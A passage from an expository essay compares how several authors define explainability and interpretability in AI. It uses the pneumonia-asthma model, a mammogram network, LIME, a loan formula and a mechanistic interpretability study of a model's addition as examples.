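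The pneumonia researchers could have required that asthma never lower the predicted risk. In a logistic regression, the weight on asthma would then have been zero, because the data favored a negative weight, and asthma would have had no effect on the prediction. The model would no longer have contradicted the doctors' belief that asthma is dangerous, but it would not have reflected that belief either. Someone would have had to set a positive weight by hand to achieve that.

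The constraint might not even have removed the low scores. If the records also listed inhaler prescriptions, the model could have given those a negative weight instead. Most patients with asthma would then have kept their low scores, although the asthma term would have looked harmless.

The timing of expert input therefore matters. Caruana and colleagues could see the suspicious patterns for asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain because they had trained their readable model without such constraints. If doctors had written constraints for all three conditions beforehand, the patterns would not have appeared in the model's graphs, and the researchers might not have noticed how strongly the data reflected existing care.

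Broniatowski also warns that imposing a monotonic constraint without knowledge of the subject can simplify a model in a misleading way. Such a constraint suits the response to a dose of a drug, but not a wave. He also doubts that most people can interpret even simple models. Readers of the pneumonia model, for example, need to know what "hematocrit" means and how to read the model's graphs. He cites an experiment in which showing people a model with few features did not improve their predictions and may have made them worse at correcting its mistakes, because they had too much information. This is a good objection to expecting every user to understand a readable model. It is a weaker objection to Rudin's case for letting experts inspect the model, since the pneumonia team needed only a few people who could recognize the asthma rule as dangerous.

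### Turning one explanation into another

Erasmus and colleagues begin with an 18-layer neural network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. In a clinic, its ratings matched those of experts 90% of the time. To explain one rating, a researcher could list every weight in the network, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. Almost nobody could use this explanation, but the rating follows from it by deduction, so it meets Hempel's standard for scientific explanations, which deduce an event from facts and at least one law. Erasmus and colleagues argue that networks also meet the standards of three other accounts of explanation, based on statistics, causes and mechanisms. Adding layers makes such explanations harder to understand, but they are still explanations.

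Interpretation is the further step of turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. There are several ways to do this:

- Narrowing: the new explanation covers fewer cases. A network that computes absolute values, for example, simply returns its input when the input is positive.
- Approximation: a simpler model with similar outputs takes the network's place.
- Translation: the new explanation is equivalent to the old one but in a more familiar form.

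LIME combines the first two. Narrowing alone can help with the loan formula. If the applicant's debts stay at €15,000, her score is 0.4 × income points − 18, so she needs 70 income points, or €70,000 a year. She can use this shorter formula without thinking about her debts, but it gives the wrong score once she pays some of them off.

Each method has limits. A decision tree can approximate a neural network as closely as anyone likes, but it tends to become so large that it is no easier to understand than the network. Translating a model into another form helps only people who know that form, just as translating a German sentence into English helps only people who read English.

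According to Erasmus and colleagues, whether something counts as an explanation depends partly on the best current theories and evidence. For example, the claim that only hexed salt dissolves can't explain why some salt dissolved, because it contradicts what chemists know. Whether a new explanation is more understandable than the old one depends on the user's psychology and background knowledge. So the explanation has to be consistent with established science, and the user has to be able to follow it, but it can contradict what she believes.

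By this standard, "asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia" does not explain why the patients survived, because it conflicts with medical knowledge, but "the model treats asthma as lowering the risk" does explain a low score. Doctors could read the original rule without help, so it needed no interpretation. The neural network did need one, and an acceptable interpretation would have had to narrow, approximate or translate the network's actual calculation. A story about age with no such relation to the calculation would not have qualified, even if doctors found it more believable.

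The account does not specify what makes one explanation more understandable than another. Erasmus and colleagues say that people have to settle this before they can judge whether an interpretation succeeded. A designer who follows Miller could therefore say, consistently with the definition, that explanations are more understandable when they agree with the user's prior beliefs. That claim has to be tested against the evidence about how people learn from explanations.

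### Defining both words by understanding

Fleisher takes understanding as the basic notion and defines "transparent" and "interpretable" to mean the same thing. Whether a system is interpretable depends on the person: a bank's formula can be interpretable to the clerk who uses it every day but not to her customer. Fleisher can therefore treat secrecy, complexity and a user's lack of technical training together as sources of opacity, because each leaves someone unable to understand the system.

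Fleisher's definitions require understanding to "a sufficient degree" but don't specify the degree, which has to depend on the person's purpose. A law that required banks to use models that are interpretable in his sense would have to specify who must understand them and for what purpose.

On this view, a doctor's beliefs matter because they affect what she can do with an explanation. Learning about the asthma rule can make her beliefs about the model more coherent, which is what Fleisher wants explanations to do. She doesn't have to believe asthma is harmless. The readable pneumonia model is interpretable to her even if she thinks it should never be used.

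Páez would replace the term "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". He disputes that traditional accounts of explanation apply to neural networks as they do to natural phenomena, and he thinks explainability, as XAI researchers use the word, has little in common with scientific explanation. He would judge whether people understand a system by how successfully they use it. A doctor who disagrees with the model's low scores for asthma patients can still use it well by ignoring those scores and relying on it for other patients, whereas a doctor who expected the low scores uses it badly if she sends the asthma patients home.

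This test needs a wide enough range of cases. In a clinic that saw no patients with asthma, a doctor who didn't know about the rule would do as well as one who did. If success meant only good results so far, both would understand the model equally well, which seems wrong. The new label would also leave much of the old dispute unresolved, since people could still disagree about who has to understand the system and how much of it.

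### Two words and two kinds of understanding

Explainability and interpretability do not clearly correspond to the two kinds of understanding that epistemologists distinguish. Applied to AI, these are understanding why a model made one decision and understanding the model as a whole. Fleisher's definitions come closest to such a correspondence, because he defines "explainable" in terms of single decisions and "interpretable" in terms of the model. Even he says, however, that the whole discussion is plausibly about understanding-why.

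The match fails for Rudin's definitions in both directions. A readable model gives its users an explanation of each decision as well as a view of the whole. A post-hoc explanation can also cover a whole model, as when a decision tree imitates a neural network on every kind of input. And a model can be consistent with domain knowledge without giving users much understanding of either its individual decisions or the model as a whole. Broniatowski describes models that combine many weak predictors but are constrained so that the predicted risk never falls as a chosen feature increases. A user of such a model knows only the direction of that feature's effect, and may be unable to say why the model gave a particular patient a high score.

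According to Erasmus and colleagues, someone can interpret an explanation of a single mammogram rating or of the network's behaviour in general. Their distinction between explanation and interpretation is therefore independent of the one between decisions and models.

Broniatowski's terms fit worst. He links interpretation with "why?" and explanation with "how?", but his "why" asks about purpose. In his example, a lending system is meant to recommend loans, it does this by computing credit scores, and a neural network computes the scores. Moving up this hierarchy shows why a part is there, and moving down shows how it works. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her wants to know what the decision depended on, and that answer lies further down, in what Broniatowski calls the explanation. The driver with the engine light has an interpretation in his sense as soon as she knows that she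 should see a mechanic, even if she understands neither why the light came on nor how the engine works.

### Where mechanistic interpretability belongs

Mechanistic interpretability is research that describes the computation inside a trained network. One example is the study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The field's results would count as interpretability under only some of the definitions.

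| Definition | Place of the addition study | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski | Explanation | It describes a mechanism and does not tell users what to do with the answer. |
| Rudin | Mostly explanation of a black box | The researchers built a second network to study one that was already trained. |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Interpretation | It replaces a list of weights with a more understandable account of the same calculation. |
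| Fleisher | Depends on the person | It may let a researcher understand why the model answered 95 and mean nothing to a customer. |

Erasmus and colleagues' account fits the field's name best. They point out that researchers can describe a network's mechanism at several levels, from electronic circuits through individual nodes to what whole layers do, and that the higher levels may be easier to understand. The description of the two paths for addition belongs to a higher level. In their terms, the description of every node was already an explanation before anyone discovered the two paths.

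Rudin's definition is harder to apply. The second network resembles a post-hoc explanation, but the researchers also tested some of their conclusions on the original model. The boundary between explainability and interpretability would shift again if developers used such methods during training. One possible constraint in *Interpretable Machine Learning* is to keep different types of information separate within a model's reasoning. A network trained under that constraint could count as interpretable even if researchers still needed special tools to read it.

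Under Fleisher's definition, explaining one sum would not make the whole model interpretable. Even the researchers understand only a small part of what it does. Fleisher also warns that more discoveries of this kind may not be enough. Researchers could learn which feature of the world each part of a network tracks and still find the features so complex that they look arbitrary. People would then lack the concepts to understand an accurate description, even if it contradicted nothing they believed.

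If they later learned those concepts, as the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's, the network would become interpretable to them in Fleisher's sense without any change to the network. Constraints like those Rudin describes instead change the model to suit what people already know.
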